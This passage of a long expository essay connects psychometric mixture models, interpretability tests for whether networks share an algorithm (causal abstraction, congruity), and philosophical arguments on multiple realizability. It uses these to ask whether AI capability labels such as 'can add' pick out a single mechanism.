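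Rost's method looks for classes without specifying them in advance. Mislevy and Verhelst (1987), in *Modeling Item Responses When Different Subjects Employ Different Solution Strategies*, started instead from a theory of how people solve the items. Their main example is a test in which people judge whether a drawing and a rotated drawing show the same object. Some people rotate the object in their minds, so items with larger rotations are harder for them. Others compare the drawings feature by feature, so items with more features are harder for them.

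If the test-maker gives many features to the items with small rotations and few to those with large rotations, the two strategies produce opposite patterns of errors. Mislevy and Verhelst worked through a three-item test, assuming that 75% of people use rotation. If someone misses the item with the smallest rotation but gets the other two right, the probability that this person uses rotation falls to 28%.

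The researcher uses a theory of the possible mechanisms to decide which items to write, as in the tests designed to expose shortcuts in BERT. The model also assumes that each person uses one strategy throughout the test, but the children Siegler studied used more than one when adding. In *Latent-response Rasch models for strategy shifts in problem-solving processes*, Rijkes and Kelderman developed a related model that allows people to shift between strategies, and illustrated it with the balance-beam answers of 484 Dutch children.

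### Classes that do not exist

A mixture model can also find classes in a population that has none. Bauer and Curran showed this for growth mixture models, which sort people by how they change over time. These models usually assume that scores within each class follow a bell curve. If the scores of a single population are skewed, a model with several classes may fit them better than a model with one, because overlapping bell curves can approximate the skew. The estimates for the separate classes then mean very little.

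Muthén responded in *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling* with new statistical tests for the number of classes and a check against outside evidence. A class is more credible if it predicts something that the researchers did not use to find it. In Muthén's example, the pupils whose mathematics achievement developed poorly from Grade 7 to Grade 10 were more likely to drop out of high school.

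The mixture Rasch model has a similar weakness. It assumes that all items separate strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by multiplying θ − b by a discrimination a, which can differ between items. Suppose two items both have a difficulty of 0 but their discriminations are 0.5 and 2. People with an ability of 1 get the first item right 62% of the time and the second 88%, while people with an ability of −1 get them right 38% and 12% of the time. The second item is easier than the first for strong test-takers but harder for weak ones, even though everyone belongs to one population. A mixture Rasch model can account for this reversal only by putting the strong and the weak into different classes. Alexeev, Templin and Cohen confirmed the problem by simulation in *Spurious Latent Classes in the Mixture Rasch Model*, where data from a two-parameter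 model with one class required more than one class under the mixture Rasch model.

In other simulations, mixture Rasch models produced false classes when abilities had a bimodal or uniform distribution, while mixture models with discrimination parameters were more robust.

### Differences between people and processes within them

Even if a single ability scale fits a population perfectly, it may not describe anything that happens inside a person. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argued this for psychological measurement in general in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. Suppose the model gives people at a certain level of intelligence a 0.70 probability of answering an item correctly. This could mean that each of them has a 70% chance of getting it right, or that 70% of them would always get it right and 30% never would. The results of a test given once to many people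 are consistent with both.

Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein taking an intelligence test that asks for the next number in the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. Einstein reads the numbers, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. The explanation of his answer involves perception, memory and insight, but intelligence is not one of the steps. In their view, the intelligence scale describes how Einstein differs from other people. Two people at the same point on the scale may fail the same item for different reasons, one because he has trouble remembering a series of patterns and the other because he has trouble imagining rotations.

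They also cite simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues in which each person's scores varied over time according to a different structure, with one underlying factor for some people and two or more for others. A simple model with one or two factors still fitted the differences between people at a single moment extremely well. A model's good fit to differences between people is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

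Borsboom and colleagues accept that the two kinds of difference can match, as they do for height: platform shoes help Einstein reach a high shelf in the same way that being a taller person would. For most psychological scales, nobody had checked whether they match. Where the structure differs from person to person, Borsboom and colleagues call the construct "locally heterogeneous". They describe the processes that produce such a scale as realizing it, which is close to saying that an ability is multiply realizable.

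Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it has effects within individuals. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), where he credited the argument with making explicit the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. The disagreement is about what counts as a cause, and Weinberger's position does not make it any safer to infer a person's mental process from a scale fitted to differences between people.

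### Language models as test-takers

Researchers now fit the same kinds of test model to AI systems. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, date the use of item response models in language processing to 2016. They also cite a 2024 finding that 100 well-chosen questions can reproduce the ranking of AI models on a 14,000-question benchmark. Using fewer questions saves much computing, but questions chosen to measure one general ability may not distinguish between strategies.

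*GIM* itself is a benchmark of 820 problems that Meta published in August 2026. Most problems require several kinds of reasoning at once, such as a river-crossing puzzle with added weight limits. The researchers fitted a two-parameter model to 53 test-takers. All but one were language models at a particular setting for how long to "think" before answering, and the last was a pilot group of people working with AI. Five language models, some of them also among the test-takers, graded the answers. Because some graders were more lenient than others, the formula has an extra term for the grader:

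log-odds of the score = a × (θ − b) + leniency of the grader + random error.

The thinking setting made a large difference. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, had an ability of 0.17 with medium thinking and −0.85 with thinking off. On a problem with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, these abilities correspond to scores of about 0.54 and 0.30.

The thinking setting might work like platform shoes, in the terms of Borsboom and colleagues: more thinking would change a model's results on individual problems in the same way as replacing it with a more capable model. One scale would then describe both kinds of difference. The fitted statistical model assumes this, because it gives each problem a single difficulty for all 53 test-takers. Estimating the difficulties separately with thinking on and off would test this assumption.

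Patel and colleagues estimated ability separately for different categories of problem. Most of these estimates were within a few tenths of a unit of the model's overall ability, though some models were stronger in particular categories, such as Claude 4.6 Opus in temporal reasoning. The researchers attribute the similarity to the problems, each of which draws on several kinds of reasoning, so it may not show that the models differ mainly in one general ability. Such a test is poorly suited to finding differences in strategy.

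When the groups are known, test developers can check more directly for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability have different chances of getting an item right depending on their group. For AI models, the groups could be developers, architectures or thinking settings. A multiple-choice question whose answer is C would show differential functioning if some models favour the letter C and others do not, as in Ali's study of 24 models. In tests of people, however, obvious groups such as men and women often correspond only weakly to the latent classes that a mixture model finds, and an AI model's developer may be an equally poor guide to its mechanism.

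A mixture model does not require choosing the groups in advance, but it needs many test-takers. Sen and Cohen (2022), in *The Impact of Sample Size and Various Other Factors on Estimation*, found that mixture item response models for right-or-wrong answers needed more than 2,000 people for stable results, and even more when there were more classes. *GIM* has 53 test-takers, and the largest leaderboard in Kim and colleagues' study of shared errors has 349. Even without separate classes, the 820 problems in *GIM* require 1,640 difficulty and discrimination values. Two equal classes would require 3,280, each estimated from about 26 test-takers.

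Once the classes are known, adding more problems helps to place each model in one, but it does not make up for having too few test-takers. A model that gets everything right is also hard to place, because it fits every class. Mixture Rasch models can also produce false classes when the distribution of abilities has two separate peaks. This could happen with AI models, since in *GIM* those without thinking form a distinct group at the bottom of the ranking.

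The shortage is worse because the formulas treat test-takers as independent, but many models are modified copies of others. The 47 reported entries in *GIM*, for example, come from only 22 models. Such copies can increase the number of classes a researcher accepts. Rost chose the model with the lowest Akaike information criterion, which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, a measure of fit. On a ten-item test, a second class adds 18 parameters to the mixture Rasch model. If it improves the log-likelihood by 12, the criterion rises by 36 − 24 = 12, and the researcher keeps one class. Now suppose the data also include an exact copy of every test-taker, which adds no information. The improvement doubles to 24, the criterion falls by 48 − 36 = 12, and the researcher accepts a second class.

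Related models also share quirks from their training data. If one family's training data included the answers to ten of the items, those items will be easy for the whole family, and a mixture model may group the family into its own class. The class would be real, but it would reflect the models' training data and not how they reason. Keeping only one model from each family would reduce this problem but make the sample even smaller.

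Language models are easier to test repeatedly than people, because every run can start from the same weights with no record of earlier runs. To find out whether John has a 70% chance of answering an item correctly or belongs to the 70% of people who always get it right, a psychologist would have to ask him the same question many times and erase his memory of it each time. Patel and colleagues ran most models five times on each problem. Repeated runs measure how much one model's answers vary, but they do not add independent test-takers.

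Researchers can create more test-takers by training many small models from different random starting points, as Yang and Park did with 278 models of an artificial map. They can then look inside the models to check whether those in the same class share a mechanism, which is much harder with children. These models would show which strategies one design and one set of training data can produce, but commercial models differ in both.

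## When two networks count as running the same algorithm

Two separately trained networks always differ in some internal detail, so deciding whether they run the same algorithm requires a standard for how much difference to allow. Researchers disagree about how much to allow and whether one standard can suit every purpose.

### Matching the grain of description

Bechtel and Mundale (1997) argue in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* that the usual examples of multiple realizability look convincing partly because they compare descriptions of different grain, or level of detail. "Hunger" covers both humans and octopuses only if it means something as general as a state that leads to seeking food. The two species seek different foods in different ways, so a more detailed description would assign them different mental states. Philosophers who compare the general mental state with a detailed account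 of each nervous system will find one state with two realizers. If both descriptions had the same level of detail, mental states and brain states might match one to one. A longer version with the same title (1999) makes the same argument, which philosophers now discuss as the grain problem.

Bechtel and Mundale argued that neuroscientists already use coarse descriptions of the brain. In the early 20th century, Korbinian Brodmann compared the brains of 55 species and gave the same number to areas that he thought corresponded. Researchers still study human vision largely by studying monkey brains.

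Sungsu Kim, in *Testing Multiple Realizability*, replied that this is the wrong sort of evidence. Humans and monkeys inherited these areas from common ancestors, so the similarity is weak evidence about whether a different brain could do the same job. The relevant evidence comes from traits that evolved separately. The same caution applies to AI models. The 100 copies of BERT started from identical weights, so their similarities may come from those weights. Models trained from different random starting points are a better test of whether a task requires one particular mechanism.

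It is also unclear how to keep the grain constant between descriptions of a capability and descriptions of its mechanism. The forum post *What is “the grain problem”?* points out that psychological descriptions are easy to order from coarse to fine, as with vision, colour vision and three-colour vision, but that no obvious order of brain descriptions corresponds to this one. Similarly, describing a network by its attention heads is coarser than describing it by its neurons, but nothing determines which description is as coarse as "can add".

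Even so, Bechtel and Mundale's criticism applies to many claims about AI, because a test score describes very coarsely what a model does, while a circuit describes in fine detail how it does it. For example, a finer description of behaviour is enough to distinguish the BERT copies, which gave different answers on the HANS sentences. The criticism does not apply to some other cases. Disc and torus networks can both answer every possible sum correctly, so even a complete list of their answers would not distinguish them.

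### Strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists needed a standard for judging whether a computer model matches human thought. A program is weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn asked for strong equivalence, which also requires the program to go through the same steps as the person.

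What counts as a step depends on which operations a system can perform directly. Pylyshyn called these operations and the system's basic resources its functional architecture, and argued that every algorithm presupposes one. A lookup table needs a machine that can fetch an entry by its name. A Turing machine, which stores its symbols in a line on a tape, cannot do this in one step. It can imitate the operation by searching along the tape, but Pylyshyn would then say that the machine being imitated, not the Turing machine, runs the lookup algorithm.

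Strong equivalence therefore requires knowing which of a person's mental operations are basic. Evidence of an intermediate stage shows that an operation is not basic. Such evidence can come from people thinking aloud, from response times or from errors. Pylyshyn cites Brown and Burton, who had to assume many small subprocesses to explain children's subtraction mistakes that seemed random and silly. But failing to find such evidence does not show that an operation is basic, because a cleverer experiment might still reveal smaller steps.

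Response times reveal little about how a transformer computes an immediate answer, because every token passes through the same number of layers whether the sum is easy or hard. But researchers can look for intermediate stages directly in the network's activity. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that they would have to do something similar for people, because they can't use processing times or verbal reports to decide between rival computational models unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state.

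### Why one definition does not fit every purpose

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of when two programs express the same algorithm, rather than just compute the same function. In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argued that no such definition exists.

One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The usual version divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. The pair 48 and 18 becomes 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6.

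The subtraction version is slower than the division version, and a child who has not learned division can still use it. Those are reasons to call the two versions different algorithms, but most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm. If a Turing machine writes each number as a row of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become the same program on that machine.

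A third version uses the distance to the nearest multiple instead of the remainder. The multiple of 18 nearest to 48 is 54, which is 6 away, so this version reaches 6 immediately and never produces 12. Mathematicians also call this the Euclidean algorithm, so they don't require two versions of the same algorithm to match in every intermediate value.

Blass and colleagues think that whether two programs count as the same algorithm depends above all on what someone wants to do with the algorithm. Two programs that need different amounts of memory may count as the same for someone programming a full-size computer, but as different for someone programming a phone. A mathematician who wants to extend Euclid's method from numbers to polynomials cares about the idea behind it, not about memory.

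Even for one person with one purpose, ordinary judgements about whether algorithms are the same do not seem to be transitive. A strict relation of sameness must be transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing the pile into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the stacks. This is mergesort if each stack has one paper, and insertion sort, a different standard algorithm, if the whole pile is one stack. Going from five papers per stack to six hardly seems to change the algorithm, but enough such changes turn mergesort into insertion sort.

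The balance beam formula raises the same difficulty, because gradually changing one number in it turns Rule I into the addition rule. These examples are good evidence against a single sharp definition of "same algorithm" for all purposes. They don't rule out measuring how similar two algorithms are, since similarity can decrease gradually along a chain of algorithms without contradiction.

### Testing an algorithm by intervention

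Interpretability researchers have a more exact standard for saying that a network runs a particular algorithm, called causal abstraction. It requires a mapping from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, such that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable. In practice, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe it, researchers test this with swaps between inputs. For the school method of addition, the test would go as follows:

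1. Write the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. One of them is the carry.
2. Choose a mapping that says which part of the network's activity holds the carry. This may be a group of neurons or a pattern spread over many.
3. Run the algorithm on 47 + 38, where the carry is 1, but replace the carry with its value from 41 + 32, which is 0. The algorithm now returns 75 instead of 85.
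4. Run the network on 47 + 38, but replace the activity that supposedly holds the carry with the matching activity from 41 + 32.
5. Check whether the network also returns 75, then repeat with many other pairs of sums.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after a swap. This test is more demanding than most activation patching because the algorithm predicts a specific answer for each swap, often one that would be wrong for the original input, whereas patching may show only that a component affects the output.

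Researchers rarely choose the mapping by hand. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation of the network's activity until the swaps work as well as possible. After the rotation, each variable has its own set of coordinates, even if every neuron contributes to all of them.

### Many explanations of one small network

If this test identified the algorithm, only one algorithm would pass for a given network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

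XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways, including these:

- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

If both inputs are 1, both formulas return 0, but the two brackets both equal 1 in the first formula and 0 in the second. The formulas therefore compute the same function through different intermediate values, and a test of the algorithm should be able to tell them apart.

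Starting from the network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logical operations in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of 45,543 readings. Starting from algorithms, they tested only two candidates and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each candidate.

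Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to four operations. The researchers could not fully search a larger network that recognises handwritten digits, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

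These totals exaggerate the uncertainty about the algorithm, because Méloux and colleagues count one algorithm in two places as two explanations, which by Marr's standard differ only in implementation. XOR also has only four input combinations, which leaves few ways to tell candidates apart. The effect of training on several operations suggests that richer tasks narrow the choice. But two different algorithms passed a perfect intervention test in the same network, so passing that test does not establish which algorithm a network runs.

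Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify leaving out any component. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that predicts a network's behaviour and allows people to control it may be good enough for many purposes. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

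### Mappings that do the work themselves

Sutter and colleagues found a more basic difficulty. They proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, however complicated, every algorithm for a task passes the swap test in every network that solves that task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, which is true of text, and that no layer loses information about the input. Every layer must have possible states that lead to each output, and the network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

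The lookup table for addition roughly illustrates why this works. It contains nothing like a carry, so it ought to fail the test. But an elaborate enough mapping could read both numbers from the table's input, work out that 47 + 38 without its carry should give 75, and direct the table to the entry for 40 + 35. The table would then return 75, as the carry algorithm predicts, but the mapping would have done the carrying.

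Sutter and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training small networks on a task with four objects. The networks had to determine whether comparing the first object with the second gives the same result, equal or unequal, as comparing the third with the fourth. One proposed algorithm makes both comparisons and then checks whether the results match. With only linear mappings allowed, this algorithm fitted the early layers well and the third layer much less well. With a flexible non-linear mapping, it fitted all the layers almost perfectly. The most complex mapping still reached more than 80% in a network with random, untrained weights.

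The researchers repeated the experiment on the name-completion task with Pythia models. Here the algorithm records whether the names in a sentence follow the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses that to choose the answer. With a non-linear mapping, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy, although those models could not do the task. The researchers scored the mappings on examples not used to train them, so simple memorisation does not explain the results.

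One algorithm for the four-object task stayed at about 50% with every mapping Sutter and colleagues used. They think their mappings were not powerful enough for it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. So in practice, some algorithms may fail the test even with flexible mappings.

Allowing only linear mappings avoids the problem but assumes that networks store information in a linear form. Sutter and colleagues cite several findings against that assumption, including the number helix. They see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. Researchers who trained probes to read information from networks had the same dispute earlier and did not resolve it.

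The results still suggest that it is useful to report how complex the mapping had to be. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the most flexible mapping fitted almost perfectly throughout training. Simpler non-linear mappings reached a perfect fit only later, and linear ones came close only in the fully trained model. A good fit is therefore evidence of what the network has learned if the mapping is simple, but may not be if the mapping is very complex.

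### The congruity test

Both difficulties affect comparisons between networks. If researchers fit one algorithm to two networks, they may conclude that the networks work alike when another algorithm would have fitted either of them equally well. Sun and Toneva, whose study appeared in March 2026, proposed a way to compare two networks without naming an algorithm. They treat two algorithmic descriptions as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test, called congruity, approximates this by comparing networks with variants of themselves:

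1. Make a variant of each network by changing parts that do not matter for the task. The variant should still run the same algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's internal activity into another's.
3. Check whether the first network is at least as close to its own variant as to the second network. Do the same for the second network.
4. Repeat for n rounds and count the comparisons, s, in which a network's own variant is at least as close.

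The score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If its own variant is closer only half the time, s/n is 1 and congruity is 1, because similarity of activity does not distinguish the two networks.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was permutation detection, which means deciding whether a list of n numbers contains each number from 1 to n exactly once. With n = 3, the answer is yes for [3, 1, 2] and no for [1, 2, 2]. One algorithm sorts the list and checks that odd and even numbers alternate. Another replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and looks for repeats.

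| Method | [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Becomes [1, 2, 3]: odd, even, odd, so yes | Stays [1, 2, 2]: odd, even, even, so no |
| Counting | Becomes [2, 0, 1]: no repeats, so yes | Becomes [0, 1, 1]: a repeat, so no |

The experiment used lists of ten numbers and six algorithms, four of which begin by sorting. Sun and Toneva wrote each algorithm in a programming language that compiles into transformers, then trained 100 networks to imitate each compiled version, including its responses to interventions. The networks had between two and six layers and varied greatly in width. All 600 were right at least 96% of the time, so it was almost impossible to tell from a network's score which algorithm it ran.

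Congruity was high between networks built to run the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. The 0.43 appears to include comparisons of each sorting algorithm with itself, so the average for two different sorting algorithms is probably lower. Even so, the test detected a similarity among the sorting methods that a verdict of "same" or "different" would have missed.

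Sun and Toneva then applied the test to name completion in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They made the variants by replacing the activity of attention heads outside the known circuits with activity from sentences with the two names swapped. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A score of 0.13 means a model's own variant was closer in about 94% of comparisons.

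This is weaker evidence about algorithms than the permutation results. Models in one family share a design and much of their training, which could make their activity similar whatever algorithm they use. In the permutation experiment, networks with the same algorithm had different designs, which reduced this problem. For language models, a comparable check would need members of one family that use different algorithms. The low score between families is also less surprising than the high scores within them, because a variant made by altering a few heads of a model stays close to that model.

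Congruity scores from different experiments are not directly comparable. Sun and Toneva also compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech, and found an average congruity of 0.48. That is higher than the score for the sorting algorithms, but it does not show that the two language tasks have more in common than the sorting algorithms do. Each score needs a baseline from its own experiment, such as the score across all token types. Congruity between the two language tasks was clearly above this baseline for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, both of which depend heavily on grammar.

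### Why sameness needs a level of description

Sun and Toneva prove that sameness becomes trivial if two networks only have to match at some level of description. Any two networks with the same outputs would then count as running the same algorithm, because they match at the level that contains just the input and the output.

Two networks can also be simplified descriptions of the same, more detailed system without working the same way. Suppose a machine runs the lookup table and the carry program side by side and averages their answers. For 47 + 38, both return 85, and so does the machine. The table and the carry program each correctly describe part of this machine, although they work differently. Sun and Toneva use this construction to show that any two networks with the same outputs are abstractions of some third network. Without a fixed level, any two such networks would therefore count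 as running the same algorithm.

The level also determines how much similar activity can reveal. Sun and Toneva prove an upper limit on the difference between two algorithmic descriptions, which in simplified form is

difference ≤ spread of the first + spread of the second + difference in activity + error terms.

The "spread" of a description is how much the networks that fit it can differ from each other. A detailed description has a small spread, so similar activity in two networks is good evidence that their descriptions nearly coincide. Similar activity is weak evidence when the spread is large, as with a vague description such as "computes the sum", which fits very different networks.

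### What there is to discover

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has only one ur-explanation, an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Blass and colleagues hold that whether two algorithms are the same depends on a person's purpose. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because a network's response to an intervention does not depend on anyone's purpose. Once researchers have fixed the level of description and the mappings they allow, whether two networks match is a matter of fact, and the answer may surprise them. One such discovery was that Llama uses ordinary addition to answer questions about months.

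The choice of level depends on the purpose, as Bechtel and Mundale also said of grain. One of the four sorting algorithms sorts the list, takes the differences between neighbours and accepts the list if all the differences are equal. As described, it would wrongly accept [2, 2, 2], where every difference is 0. The sorting method in the table above and the counting method both reject that list. A researcher should therefore separate the two sorting algorithms when predicting which faulty lists a network will accept, but group them together when predicting what happens if the sorting step breaks. Both groupings rest on facts about the algorithms, since the two accept different lists but share a sorting step.

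Researchers can't always choose the level of description for convenience. Theories of consciousness, for example, disagree about which level matters. When Chandaria and colleagues estimated the probability that current language models are conscious, they got values from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending as much on which level they treated as critical as on how they read the evidence about the models.

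Predicting what a model will do is easier, because the predictions can be checked. A level is too coarse if it groups networks that will behave differently in the cases of interest, and finer than necessary if it separates networks that will behave alike. In modular addition, disc and torus networks can therefore count as the same for someone who only needs correct sums, but not for someone who needs to predict their errors after damage.

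## Whether a capability with many mechanisms supports generalisation: the argument from jade

Researchers who know that two networks use different algorithms still have to decide how far a finding about one applies to the other. *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim (1992), argues that a category whose members work in different ways supports no generalisations of its own. Kim's main example is jade, a name that covers two different minerals. If Kim is right, and models add by different mechanisms, then "can add" may not support generalisations of its own either.

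### Green, grue and projectible properties

The argument relies on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's idea of projectibility. A property is projectible if finding something true of some of its instances gives reason to expect it of the others. If nine pieces of copper conduct electricity, there is good reason to expect a tenth piece to conduct it. But if nine of the ten coins in someone's pocket are copper, that gives little reason to expect the tenth to be copper. All ten may be copper, but establishing that requires looking at every coin.

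Goodman's best-known example uses the invented word "grue", which here describes a thing that is green and examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. For emeralds that nobody examines before 2050, however, the first statement predicts green stones and the second predicts blue ones, and only the first prediction is reasonable.

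Whether a statement looks like a list of alternatives depends partly on the vocabulary. The definition of "grue" contains an "or", but Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, points out that any sentence about green emeralds has an equivalent that uses "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", and this equivalent contains an "or" too. So if something is wrong with mixed categories, it must lie in the things they cover rather than in the "or".

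### Kim's argument

Jade is either jadeite or nephrite, two minerals with different molecular structures. It is therefore a disjunctive kind, a category whose members share only that each is one of several different things. Suppose geologists have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, but then learn that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and no evidence about nephrite. "Jade is green" combines a claim about each mineral, and the geologists have tested only the claim about jadeite.

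Kim thought that pain was in the same position if it was multiply realizable. His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. A generalisation is a scientific law only if it is projectible.
2. Generalisations about a disjunctive kind are not projectible, because evidence about one sort of member is not evidence about the others.
3. Pain has different physical realizers in different creatures, such as humans, reptiles and (let us suppose) Martians.
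4. A regularity about pain holds in a creature because of how that creature's realizer works.
5. Evidence about human pain is therefore no reason to expect the same regularity in Martians.
6. So there are no laws about pain as such, only laws about human pain, reptile pain and so on.

For instance, experiments might establish that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. If Martian brains are wired differently, the human results give no reason to expect that such pains would make Martians anxious too.

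Without step 2, evidence would be too easy to get. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates this with a set of records in which ibuprofen helped all 50,000 people with arthritis. These people also belong to the category "has arthritis or lupus". If that category were projectible, the records would support the claim that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus. This claim implies that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, although the records contain no information about lupus.

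Kim's argument does not apply to every category that can be split in two. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but this does not make emeralds a disjunctive kind. Kim's reason is that the two groups are alike in the respects that matter, whereas jadeite and nephrite are not. The argument therefore applies to a capability only if the mechanisms behind it are sufficiently different, which is an empirical question.

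Kim also argued that a particular pain can cause only what its physical realizer can cause, since otherwise new causal powers would appear from nowhere. Because sciences group things by what they can cause, he concluded that pains with dissimilar realizers belong in different groups. Similarly, when a lookup table answers a sum, everything it does results from retrieving an entry, and its being "able to add" has no further effect.

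Kim thought psychology could still be a science, but as a set of local sciences, one for each kind of physical structure. He accepted that individuals might differ so much that the groups sharing a structure became too small to be worth studying, and considered it fortunate that people are similar enough for a human psychology. Researchers who study neural networks need similar luck, because if every training run produced its own mechanism, each network would require its own science. The name-completion circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia suggest that mechanisms don't vary that much, at least among transformers.

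He also distinguished concepts from properties. People who use the word "jade" share criteria for applying it, such as colour and hardness, so they share a concept, but the concept need not pick out a single property. On this view, "arithmetic" could remain a useful word for sorting models by their scores even if the models shared no single property that explained those scores.

In one way the argument is stronger for capability labels than for pain. The functionalists Kim was addressing could say that all pains have the same pattern of causes and effects. Capability labels require only the right answers, so the lookup table and the carry program share less than a human pain and a Martian pain would. But many AI models share a basic design and much of their training data, which makes it more likely that a finding about one will hold for another.

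### Fodor's reply

Fodor replied in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous after All These Years* (1997). He thought that whether there are laws about multiply realized pains was an empirical question that nobody could answer in advance. Loewer, in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, quotes him as writing that "only God gets to decide whether there are laws about pains".

This is a fair objection to ruling out such laws without looking. Some regularities seem to hold across varied models. For example, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate language models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. But a regularity across unlike realizers needs an explanation, because if the realizers have nothing relevant in common, it is a remarkable coincidence that they all obey the same law. Loewer calls one reading of Fodor's view, on which the laws of the special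 sciences are independent of physics in a strong metaphysical sense, "immensely implausible".

Fodor also thought that jade was a misleading comparison. According to Block, Fodor held that the list of things that could be jade is closed, because only jadeite and nephrite qualify, while the list of possible realizers of pain is open, because a silicon creature might feel pain even if no such creature exists. Block answers that an open list helps Kim, because projecting to cases that nobody has identified is even harder. The capability "can add" also has an open list of mechanisms, so a finding that holds for every known way of adding might fail for the next architecture.

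Sober discusses a further argument that Fodor published in 1998. Put in terms of capabilities, it compares two hypotheses:

- Models that add by mechanism A or mechanism B pass an algebra test.
- Mechanisms A and B are both ways of being able to add, and all models that can add pass the algebra test.

The hypothesis about all models that can add is logically stronger, because it also covers mechanisms that nobody has seen. Fodor held that researchers should prefer the strongest claim that fits the evidence, other things being equal. Sober objects that the two hypotheses are not rivals, because both can be true. He adds that just attaching an irrelevant claim to a well-supported hypothesis makes it logically stronger. Fodor believed a more careful version of his rule would avoid this problem. Even so, someone evaluating a new model needs evidence about its untested mechanism, and preferring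 the stronger claim does not provide any.

### Why unlike realizers may share properties

Block supplies an explanation that Fodor's reply lacks. His Disney Principle holds that the laws of nature limit the ways of building something that can do a given job. Teacups think and talk in Disney films, but a real object would need much more structure than a teacup to do either. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design then push different systems towards solutions that work. Pens differ in material and mechanism, but they do not dissolve in ink. Eyes that evolved separately all need a transparent part, because they have to carry light to a sensitive surface without losing the information in it.

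Block therefore distinguishes between design properties, which come from these pressures and limits and can be expected in many realizers, and realization properties, which are side effects of one particular way of doing the job.

His example of a design property comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who studied how animals and people extend what they have learned about one thing to similar things. Someone who enjoys an unfamiliar fruit will probably choose another that resembles it. In all the data Shepard examined, including pigeons' perception of colour and people's perception of Morse code, the probability of generalising fell roughly exponentially with psychological distance, or how different the two things seem:

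probability of generalising ≈ e^(−k × distance),

where k sets how fast the probability falls. If the probability is one half at a distance of 1, it is one quarter at 2 and one eighth at 3. Shepard showed that a good engineer would build in this kind of curve, given a few simple assumptions about the environment. Block would therefore expect it in the next evolved creature, and even in an all-purpose artificial intelligence.

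His example of a realization property is a toothache that pilots in unpressurised aircraft felt during the Second World War when their sinuses expanded. Air force dentists traced the pain to old dental work done without a local anaesthetic. Selection is very unlikely to have favoured this effect, so we have little reason to expect it in creatures whose pain works differently, unless they inherited it from a common ancestor.

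Block concludes that kinds are "relative and graded". The kind perception is useful for predicting how a creature will generalise, but much less so for predicting what it will feel after losing a hand. Even jade is somewhat projectible. People class jadeite and nephrite together largely because they look alike, so finding a million green pieces of jadeite gives some reason to expect nephrite to be green, but hardly any reason to expect the two minerals to share a deeper chemical property.

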